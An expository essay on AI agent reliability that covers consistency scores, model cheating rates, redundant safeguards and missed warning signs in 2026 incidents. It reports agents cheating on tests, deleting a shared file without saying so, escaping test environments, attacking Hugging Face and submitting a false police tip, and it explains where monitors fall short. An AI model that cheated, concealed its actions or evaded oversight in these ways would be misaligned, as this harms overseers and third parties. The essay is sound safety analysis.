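Delay can also do harm, and some tasks are useless if done late. An agent that blocks stolen credit cards has to act before the thief's purchase goes through, even though it will sometimes block an honest customer. In such cases a company can still limit the size of each action and the total. If the shop lets its email agent refund up to $50 at a time and $500 a day, and sends larger requests to an employee, most customers get their money immediately. The agent can then wrongly refund at most $500 for each day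 until the owner next checks the accounts.

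## How reliable one agent is and what backups add

The daily cap limits how much the shop's email agent can wrongly refund, but the owner still doesn't know how often the agent will be wrong. The usual test is to give an agent a set of tasks, once each, and report its accuracy, the share it completes correctly. An agent with 80 percent accuracy might fail the same fifth of its tasks every time, or it might fail any task one time in five, and running each task only once can't show which.

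### Measuring a single agent

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran every task five times under identical conditions to tell these agents apart. The Princeton University group tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and pays refunds. The group used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

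Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes when a tool fails, a data format changes or a customer words the same request differently. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is whether it breaks rules and how much harm results. They left safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a disaster the other 1 percent could still have a high average.

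Outcome consistency, the most important of their consistency measures, has a simple formula. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs at one task, its score for that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

and its overall score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent approves a refund in three runs out of five and refuses the identical request in the other two. Then *p* is 0.6 and the score is 0.04. Four successes out of five give 0.36. Five out of five give 1, and so do none out of five, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

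Two agents with 60 percent accuracy can therefore have very different scores. An agent that always succeeds at the same 60 tasks out of 100 scores 1, and the shop can give the other 40 tasks to an employee. An agent that succeeds at each task in three of five runs scores 0.04, and the shop cannot know which of its results to check. Five runs give only a rough estimate, though. An agent with a 50 percent chance of success on every run would score 0.2 on average, even though its true score is 0.

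Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. Small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so, perhaps because a large model can attempt a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one. Most agents coped well when Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made tools fail 20 percent of the time, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

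Recent models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model. Calibration also improved, so when an agent reports 80 percent confidence, it is now right closer to 80 percent of the time. But calibration does not tell the shop which answers to check. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time and reports 90 percent confidence after every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the 10 percent it got wrong. Agents got better at separating their own successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it.

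Rabanser and colleagues state several limits of their study. They used two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and ran each with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working. An AI model judged the rule violations. The researchers also set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

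The formula itself may explain part of the gap between accuracy and reliability. An agent that improves from no successes out of five to three out of five is more useful, but its score for that task falls from 1 to 0.04. Models that are beginning to solve harder tasks will therefore tend to look inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that no agent is close to that on realistic tasks. They add that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

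### How often agents cheat

Cheating can also inflate an agent's measured accuracy. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a set of hacking exercises. The average pass rate was 41.5 percent, but in 37.1 percent of the passes the agent had cheated, for example by finding a published solution online. Without those passes, the rate was 26.1 percent.

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. A Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), also gives the highest and lowest rates.

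| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Some of this cheating would count as an accident in a real company. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

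The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, so choosing a model is one of the most effective safety decisions an ordinary company makes. The developer's name is a poor guide, since cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. Buyers also can't assume that a more capable model is more honest. CyberScoop reported in July 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had found no relation between cheating and capability in its own tests, and that researchers there suspected training methods were responsible for the cheating.

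The large differences between models are more trustworthy than the exact rates. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, which is too wide to rank it reliably against models with similar rates. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Results also depend heavily on the task. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents chances to skip checks or tamper with the scoring, 13 models cheated between 0 and 13.9 percent of the time. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at one early set of programming tasks. A company would learn most by testing two or three candidate models on its own work.

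### Errors over many steps

A task may take an agent hundreds of steps, so even a small error rate per step can make failure likely. If each step succeeds with probability *a*, and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is *a*ⁿ. An agent that succeeds at 99 percent of steps completes a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time, and one that succeeds at 99.9 percent completes it 90 percent of the time. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) use these figures to argue that better models alone will not make agents reliable enough for business.

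But the formula assumes that an agent never corrects an error, and agents correct errors constantly. The shop's bug-fixing agent writes a faulty line, sees a test fail and rewrites the line. If it makes an error in 1 percent of its steps but repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1 percent of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. Without any repairs, an agent with a 1 percent error rate would complete a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. Claude Mythos 5 was still working effectively after 1,400 actions in July, so current agents must either have an error rate far below 1 percent or recover from nearly all their errors.

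To recover from an error, an agent has to notice it and be able to undo it. A failed test is easy to notice, but a refund to the wrong customer produces the same confirmation message as a refund to the right one, so the agent carries on without noticing the mistake.

The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly. Suppose that the agent never errs in half of its tasks, because they are easy, and errs in 2 percent of its steps in the other half. The average is still 1 percent, but the agent now completes 57 percent of its 100-step tasks instead of 37 percent, because the errors are concentrated in tasks that would mostly have failed anyway. Clustered errors therefore make a long chain of steps more likely to succeed. But they make backups less effective, because a case that gets past one safeguard is then likely to get past the next.

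### What extra safeguards are worth

Redundancy means having more than one part that can do the same job, so that if one fails, another can do it. Suppose the shop has three safeguards against a dangerous database command: a permission limit, an AI monitor and an employee who reviews unusual commands. If each misses 1 dangerous command in 100, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only 1 dangerous command in a million.

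Now suppose that all three rely on a label in the settings file that says whether a database is live or a test copy. If the label is wrong, the permission system allows the command, the monitor considers it harmless and the employee approves it. This is a common-cause failure. If each safeguard misses a share *q* of dangerous commands, and a share *s* of those misses comes from a cause that defeats every safeguard at once, then *n* safeguards together miss

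*s* × *q* + ((1 − *s*) × *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 1 in 100, the results are:

| Number of safeguards | Independent | 1% of misses share a cause | 10% of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

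When a tenth of the misses share a cause, three safeguards all miss the same error a thousand times as often as they would if their misses were independent. The second safeguard still helps a great deal, but the third adds little and the fourth almost nothing. At that point, correcting the label would help the shop more than hiring another reviewer.

A miss rate of 1 in 100 is also optimistic. Kouremetis measured one common safeguard, an instruction not to cheat, by comparing prompts with and without it. The strictest version listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent of runs, so about a quarter of the cheating remained. Three independent safeguards of that quality would together miss 1 case in 64. In four of the 22 models, a prompt against cheating increased it. Agents also switched from searching the web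 to probing the software that ran the test, so one safeguard can change what the next safeguard has to catch.

### Programs and models that fail together

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on ordinary software. Some engineers had proposed making critical software safer by asking separate teams to write the same program and putting the versions' outputs to a vote. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities work separately from the same specification, each writing a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers then ran every version on a million test inputs.

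The programs were individually good, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently, and eight versions failed together on two inputs. Some students had made the same mistake. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. Separate teams cannot easily prevent this second kind of overlap, because the problem itself makes those inputs difficult.

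Voting still helped. On average, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. Based on the counts of joint failures, a majority vote among three versions would have failed on about 37, averaged over every possible group of three. If the failures had been independent, the figure would have been about 1. Voting would therefore have cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19, but an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of several hundred.

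Language models probably have more in common than those students did, since companies train them on much of the same text. The study by Kim and colleagues that found two models giving the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time when both were wrong also found that larger, more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If two models chose their wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time. The much higher rate in the study makes a wrong majority more likely.

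Patel and colleagues instead report the correlation between two agents' errors, which concerns whether both fail on the same task at all. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The correlation was 0.42 for agents on the same model. It fell to 0.18 when the researchers increased the randomness of the model's answers, and to about 0.08 for agents on models from different families.

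These figures are for agents that work separately. Agents that can see each other's work can also fail together because cheating can spread between them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem where they had nothing to copy (70 percent, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen an empty record).

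In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. If two agents each cheated 2 percent of the time independently, both would cheat in 1 case in 2,500. If the second instead cheated 44 percent of the time when the first did, both would cheat in about 1 case in 114, making the second agent a much weaker backup. A team that uses one agent to check another should therefore keep rejected work out of the record that both can read. An organization used to sharing lessons from failure might not think to do this.

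### Voting among agents

Patel and colleagues work for Lyzr, a company that sells software for building agents. Their system breaks a job into small steps, gives each step to five agents running on inexpensive models, and keeps the answer most of them agree on. If the vote is close, it adds more agents, up to 13. They report that this reduces errors from 50,000 per million steps for a single such agent to 3.4 per million, the "six sigma" standard that manufacturers use for defects.

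That figure does not come from counting errors. The paper's appendix derives it from the binomial formula, which gives the chance that most of a group of independent agents are wrong. For five agents that each err 5 percent of the time, at least three must err, and the chance is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

or about 1,160 errors per million. For 13 agents, the same formula gives about 1 per million, so 3.4 is not even the correct result of the calculation, only the target. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low would take almost 900,000 checked steps without an error.

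The paper's own measurements contradict the claim. In its formula for correlated errors, a share of cases equal to the correlation behaves as if there were only one agent. With a correlation of 0.08 and an individual error rate of 5 percent, these cases alone contribute 0.08 × 0.05, or 4,000 errors per million. That is an upper limit, but it is more than a thousand times the advertised figure, and adding agents does not reduce it. Patel and colleagues write that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but their fraction gives one minus the highest tolerable correlation. Solving their formula for 13 agents puts that correlation at about 0.00005.

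Even at 4,000 errors per million, the group errs about a twelfth as often as one agent, so voting is still useful. Five agents achieve most of this gain, with at most about 5,100 errors per million, so the other eight add cost but very little reliability. A company that adds a poor model for variety may gain nothing. If two agents each err 1 percent of the time and a third errs half the time, their majority vote is wrong 1 percent of the time, exactly as often as one of the good agents alone.

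Voting also has to happen before an agent acts. Five agents can each calculate an invoice total and a program can compare the totals, but only one agent should send the payment. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the agents share and does not suit tasks without a single correct answer.

The paper presents the system as an application of high-reliability theory and matches its features to Weick and Sutcliffe's principles. The comparison fails for deference to expertise, which the paper equates with a majority vote. On an aircraft carrier, one sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing even if everyone else thinks the deck is clear. If only one of five agents notices that the database is the wrong one, it loses the vote four to one. For dangerous actions, a better rule is to let any agent halt the work and ask a person, although this produces more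 false alarms.

### When backups cause harm

Perrow and Sagan objected that redundancy can make a system less safe even when the backups work. One reason is that a safeguard can itself fail and cause an accident. In 1966, a metal plate added as a safety feature came loose inside the Fermi reactor near Detroit and blocked coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Suppose that the shop's agent makes a dangerous mistake in 1 task out of 1,000, that each safeguard independently misses 1 mistake in 100, and that each safeguard itself causes an accident in 1 task out of a million. With one safeguard, the shop can expect 11 accidents per million tasks. With two it can expect 2.1, with three 3.0 and with four 4.0. Two safeguards are best, because any more would cause more accidents than they prevent. The best number depends on the rates, but beyond some point another safeguard always does harm.

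Adding agents has a similar drawback. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares groups of agents to firms that grow past their most efficient size and spend more and more effort on coordination. A designer has to weigh the benefit of another specialized agent against the misunderstandings it introduces.

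Redundancy can also hide faults. If the shop's permission limit stops working but its monitor catches every dangerous command, nothing bad happens, and the owner still believes there are two safeguards when there is only one. When the monitor later misses a dangerous command, the accident looks like a single surprising failure, although the first fault may be months old.

Sagan's article "The Problem of Redundancy Problem" (2004) also describes two ways backups can change people's behavior. A guard may pay less attention because other guards are on duty, and managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid. An employee who approves an agent's commands may likewise read them less carefully after learning that a monitor checks them too. If the shop then lets the agent run more commands because it has both checks, the added risk may cancel out the extra protection.

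The high-reliability researchers could reply that redundancy worked on the carriers, where crews checked each cable setting several times. The stations had to repeat the number aloud, so everyone could hear at once if one of them had stopped doing its job. Redundancy of this kind does not hide faults in the way Sagan feared.

For agents, the equivalent is to test each safeguard separately and to treat every catch by the last safeguard as a failure of the earlier ones. If the monitor blocks a command that the permission limit should have stopped, somebody fixes the permission limit that day. This answers the objection about hidden faults fairly well. It answers the objection about people less well, because an employee who approves commands alone at a screen has no one listening for the reply. It also takes staff time, which the Navy had and the shop does not.

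Organizations that run agents may be more likely to have too few safeguards than too many. After the July incidents, Anthropic admitted to "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Redundancy brings its largest gain when an organization with one layer adds a second. Anthropic has since added a program that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers, before the real tests begin, to have the model try to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment.

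Adding a second component does not always add a second layer of protection. Anthropic also uses automated monitors to find flawed training environments, in which a model can earn rewards by cheating, and people then review what the monitors flag. In some cases the reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use. The monitor and the reviewer form a chain, which works only if both do. If a monitor flags 95 percent of flawed environments and a reviewer acts on 90 percent of the correct flags, together they catch about 86 percent, less than either rate alone. The reviewer saves time by removing false alarms but does not back up the monitor.

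### Making safeguards more independent

Because shared causes limit what redundancy can achieve, an organization gains most from safeguards that work in different ways. An AI monitor may accept an agent's persuasive explanation, but a permission limit in the database applies whatever the agent says. The monitor can often distinguish a sensible refund from a foolish one, which a permission limit cannot do. A backup copy can restore data even if no one recognized the dangerous command. Two AI monitors running on the same model are much more alike than these safeguards are, even if one has a different name and a stricter prompt.

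Safeguards can also fail together because the same person set them up. If one engineer sets the shop's permissions, writes the monitor's rules and arranges the backups, a mistaken belief about which database is live can affect all three. A second person, or an outside company, is less likely to hold the same belief. For a related reason, Anthropic planned to have METR review its incidents, since outsiders do not start with the company's assumptions. But when safeguards have separate owners, each may assume that the other has made a particular check, as Anthropic and Irregular did with the internet connection. Someone therefore has to be responsible for confirming that the safeguards work together.

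Information is the easiest thing for backups to share by accident. In the wrong-label example, the shop had three different mechanisms, which could have had three different owners, but all of them relied on the same line in the settings file. The shop could separate them by using a different source of information for each. The database could refuse deletions based on its own address, which the agent cannot change. The monitor could read the database's log of what the agent did instead of the agent's summary. The employee could see how many recent customer orders a command would delete, since a test copy should not contain 40,000 of them.

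The shop can also measure how independent its safeguards are. It could plant 1,000 dangerous commands, isolated so that they can do no harm, and test each one against the permission limit and the monitor separately. If each safeguard misses 1 in 100, each will let about ten commands through. If those misses are independent, an average of only 0.1 commands will get past both. Two or more would get past both by chance in less than one in 200 such trials, so if that happened, the shop could conclude that the safeguards share a weakness and look for it in the commands that both had missed.

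## How warning signs are noticed and acted on

Planting dangerous commands shows how well safeguards catch dangers the shop has already thought of. High-reliability theorists go further and claim that an organization can prevent large failures by paying attention to small, unexpected ones. Weick and Sutcliffe call this attention "preoccupation with failure." It works only if small failures are related to large ones and people can recognize which small failures matter in time to respond.

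Some evidence supports the first condition. Language models learn many skills in training environments, which are practice tasks that reward success. Flawed environments also reward cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organizations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Cheating on a practice task is a small failure, but here it seems to have grown into a general habit. The flaws were far more concentrated than in ordinary training, so the experiment can't show how strong the link between cheating in training and worse behavior usually is.

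The second condition depends on a chain of five steps. A failure produces a signal, a system records it, a person or a monitoring program sees it, someone judges it serious, and someone acts. If each step works nine times out of ten, a signal leads to action only 59 percent of the time. With three signals, the chance that at least one leads to action rises to 93 percent, but only if whatever blocks one signal does not block the others.

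### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had several warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and later published a timeline in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised in a shared software store, and saw agents reach the internet against the rules | The activity continued |
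| June 27 | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | The store had crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the store offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and rebuilt it with some routes closed |
| July 7 | None | Hacking tests resumed |
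| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the test and on July 20 connected its agents to the break-in |

Staff or monitoring tools noticed the agents at least three times before the attack, so the early steps of the chain worked, but people had difficulty judging what they had seen. On June 27, responders correctly traced the scanning to a hacking test. They also saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Knowing about the test may have made this activity look harmless, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack.

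The response on July 5 was much stronger, but an outage prompted it. OpenAI repaired the store and reported the flaw to its manufacturer. The leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or what it meant, although responders had found it eight days earlier. The tests therefore resumed with the impossible tasks still in them, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8. The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends, when the people who know an experiment best are least likely to be at work.

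OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." It also found signals in its training records that it had not looked for at the time. In one training run behind the main model in the attack, agents communicated without permission at a roughly constant rate, but serious cases, such as passing data to one another, rose sharply. Counting violations alone would have missed that rise. OpenAI was mostly not monitoring models' reasoning in such runs, because it had concentrated that monitoring on the agents its staff used for coding.

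Hugging Face, the target of the intrusion, had a similar problem. By its own account, its tools linked the separate signs of the intrusion but did not rank the resulting alert high enough to call staff. The break-in began on a Saturday, and an alert left until Monday would be of little use against an attack this fast. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to controlling several groups of machines.

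### Records that nobody read

At Anthropic, the failure came at an earlier step. Its systems recorded everything its models did in the hacking tests, but for most tests the company ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records afterwards. If the sample were one run in ten, chosen at random, it would have about a 52 percent chance of including at least one of the seven harmful runs, and a 10 percent chance if there were only one harmful run.

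Anthropic began its full search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It first found incidents dating back to April, and later found one from January that it had missed. The Python registry's security systems had caught the malicious package within about an hour, but Anthropic learned what its model had done only when it searched its own records.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes more cases, in which models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around limits on data or on their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the July incidents and their real-world effects minimal. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*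 (Stan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that agents had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them.

The case that drew the most attention began on July 18, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, from the Philadelphia police, was about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form for tips, writing that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. Whoever wrote the instructions had evidently not thought of this harm.

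Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable." Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip. Their records showed that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

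The spam filter kept detectives from wasting time on the AI model's vague, anonymous tip, but it might also discard a similar message from a frightened witness. Anthropic published the results of its widest search for break-ins on September 9, almost three weeks before it found the tip, which suggests that people searching for one kind of harm can easily miss another.

### When warning signs become ordinary

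Staff can also see a warning sign so often that they stop regarding it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber rings sealing a booster rocket's joints had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape.

Engineers first found gas damage to a ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They identified a cause, calculated that the ring still had a margin of safety, and approved further flights. When more damage appeared, they could point to earlier flights that had returned safely with the same problem. They came to expect the damage that had once surprised them, and then to accept it as a risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually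 accept warning signs as ordinary because nothing bad has yet followed. She concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, and that each decision had looked reasonable to the people who made it. She had expected to find that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule.

Anthropic's training environments may be a modern example. By spring 2026, the company was producing them faster than it could check them. An automated monitor flagged suspicious environments, and people decided what to do about each flag. Anthropic later admitted that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

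This resembles Challenger in some ways. Production was faster than inspection, the flaws had no immediate visible effect, and the people who let them through were doing their assigned jobs. But the shuttle engineers knew the damage was real and judged it acceptable, whereas a reviewer who calls a flag a false positive has decided there is no damage. A tired or hurried reviewer can make that mistake on the first day, without any gradual change in standards. To show that deviance had become normal, we would need evidence that reviewers came to accept flaws they would once have rejected, and Anthropic's account does not describe that. The dismissed flags look more like a result of overload than of normalization, though overload may well lead to normalization.

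Anthropic's other actions that spring also count against normalization. In February it noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It took this as a sign that the model was learning to please its graders and discarded three days of training. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, flagged problems in over 10 percent of the environments, and reinstated the flagged ones only after fixing them. Both responses took time, and the February one followed a very small sign, though nobody can know whether either prevented an accident.

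OpenAI's decision on June 27 is closer to what Vaughan described, because staff knew the agents' activity was real and let it continue. The agents had been breaking the rules for a month by then without obvious harm. But there were only a few sightings in six weeks, perhaps by different people, which is too little history for a close fit. Vaughan's idea of "structural secrecy" fits better. She used the term for the way an organization's division of work keeps people from learning what their colleagues know, even when nobody is hiding anything. One group of responders at OpenAI had found the message board, but the leaders who needed to understand it had not.

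### Missed events and false alarms

AI agents can produce too many records for people to review, however attentive they are. In its widest search, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, or records of what a model wrote and did, for signs of internet access. A Claude model then reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9 percent) that the scan had selected. At two minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 307,000 hours to do that review, or a year's work for some 170 people. Two minutes is also very little time to review a run that lasted more than ten hours.

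The only severe cases among them were the seven harmful runs already known, or one for every 1.3 million transcripts in the second stage. If a reviewer wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless transcripts, there would be about 9,200 false alarms along with the seven real ones.

Any monitor has to trade missed events against false alarms. Suppose that a company runs a million agent tasks a month, that ten of them are harmful, and that a monitor gives every task a score for how suspicious it looks. Harmless tasks score 0 on average and harmful ones 3. Both groups spread around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap a little. A person spends two minutes on every task above a chosen score:

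| Score that raises an alarm | Harmful tasks caught, out of 10 | False alarms per month | Reading time per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 32 | 1 hour |
| 3 | 5.0 | 1,350 | 45 hours |
| 2 | 8.4 | 22,750 | 760 hours |
| 1 | 9.8 | 158,700 | 5,300 hours |

If a reader costs $60 an hour, each alarm costs $2 to review. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 catches 3.4 more harmful tasks a month, at about $12,500 each. That is probably worthwhile if a harmful task can wipe a customer database. Lowering it again to 1 catches only 1.4 more a month, at about $200,000 each. The company can reduce both missed harmful tasks and false alarms only with a monitor that better separates harmful tasks from harmless ones.

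The calculation assumes that people read the ten-thousandth alarm as carefully as the first. With the threshold at 2, they would see about 2,700 false alarms for every real one, and most people would start to skim. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident, and that the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

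How far to trust an alarm depends on how common the problem is. Suppose a monitor flags 95 percent of flawed training environments and 5 percent of sound ones. If a tenth of environments are flawed, roughly what Anthropic found during its freeze, about two flags in three are correct, and a reviewer should dismiss one only with good reason. If the same monitor were used to detect break-ins that occur once in a million runs, practically all its alarms would be false. A reviewer used to those false alarms would be badly prepared to review flagged training environments.

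Any company can also list the tasks its agents keep failing and read those runs first. In OpenAI's hacking test, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI worked this out only afterwards, but if it had started with the runs on those 198 tasks, it would have found most of the trouble after reviewing about a fifth of the material.

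### Whether the signs were clear at the time

A follower of Perrow would say that warning signs stand out only once people know the outcome. Before an accident, they are mixed in with many false alarms. To judge the June 27 decision fairly, an outsider would have to know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had received that month and how many had proved harmless.

This objection is strong against anyone who expects staff to predict an accident. It is weaker if the question is whether they knew enough to justify a modest precaution, such as pausing one test. By that standard, the cases differ:

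| Case | Step that failed | Time until the organization understood | Were the signs clear enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late May | Judging or acting | 8 weeks | Probably, since agents had reached the internet against the rules |
| OpenAI, June 27 | Judging | 3 weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI, restart on July 7 | Acting on the whole problem | 2 weeks | Partly |
| OpenAI, July 16 | Judging | 4 days | No |
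| Hugging Face | Judging, by software | Less than a week | Probably, since the tools had linked the signs |
| Anthropic's break-ins | Seeing | Up to 7 months | Yes, once someone looked |
| Police tip | Seeing | 10 weeks | Yes, once someone looked |

The objection is least convincing for June 27. Responders already knew that agents were communicating through a system meant for something else and using it to reach further into the network, so they did not need to foresee an attack on another company. The objection is most convincing for July 16, because many organizations use Hugging Face and few would suspect their own software after hearing of a break-in there.

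The restart on July 7 is harder to judge. OpenAI had closed the escape routes it knew about, but the agents then got out through a previously unknown flaw. Perrow's theory predicts this, and attention to the earlier signs would not have revealed the flaw. But the agents had been looking for ways out for weeks, so OpenAI could have expected them to keep looking and had someone watch the first days of the new tests, even without knowing which flaw the agents would find.

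Hindsight hardly matters for Anthropic's incidents or the police tip. Nobody misread an ambiguous sign, because nobody read the records at all.

People can miss a danger when they look only at failures and leave out the successes, as happened before the Challenger accident. The night before the launch, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, argued against flying in the cold. They showed managers the temperatures of the flights on which rings had been damaged, which revealed no obvious pattern. The presidential commission later added the undamaged flights. Of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, 3 had damage, while all 4 colder flights did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

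### Ways to find trouble sooner

Live monitoring is the largest change because it can detect trouble during a run. OpenAI now monitors its agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. If staff cannot establish within half an hour that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default that seems to have applied on June 27, when the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. OpenAI estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

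Anthropic's new live monitors block an action before it takes effect, and in the company's tests they reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in its incidents. The classifiers in Claude Fable 5, programs that screen for hacking, would have blocked all three July incidents. A separate filter that checks the actions of Anthropic's coding agent would have blocked two. These results are encouraging, but a monitor built or chosen after an accident can be expected to catch that accident. Monitors that read a model's reasoning also miss whatever the model leaves out, and Anthropic notes that models do not always write out all of their reasoning.

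Half an hour is quick enough for runs that last ten hours or more, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine seconds. Live monitoring therefore does not replace delayed deletion and backups.

Retrospective searches are slower but need no advance planning beyond keeping the records. Anthropic found in two days what it had missed for three months, so the delay was not due to the difficulty of searching. A company could run such a search every week instead of waiting for a competitor to report a problem. It should also plant a few records of known harmful runs to learn what share the search finds. Anthropic's first search overlooked some runs with internet access. Planted records would reveal a gap like that only if the company placed them across all its tests, including those it believed were sealed off from the internet.

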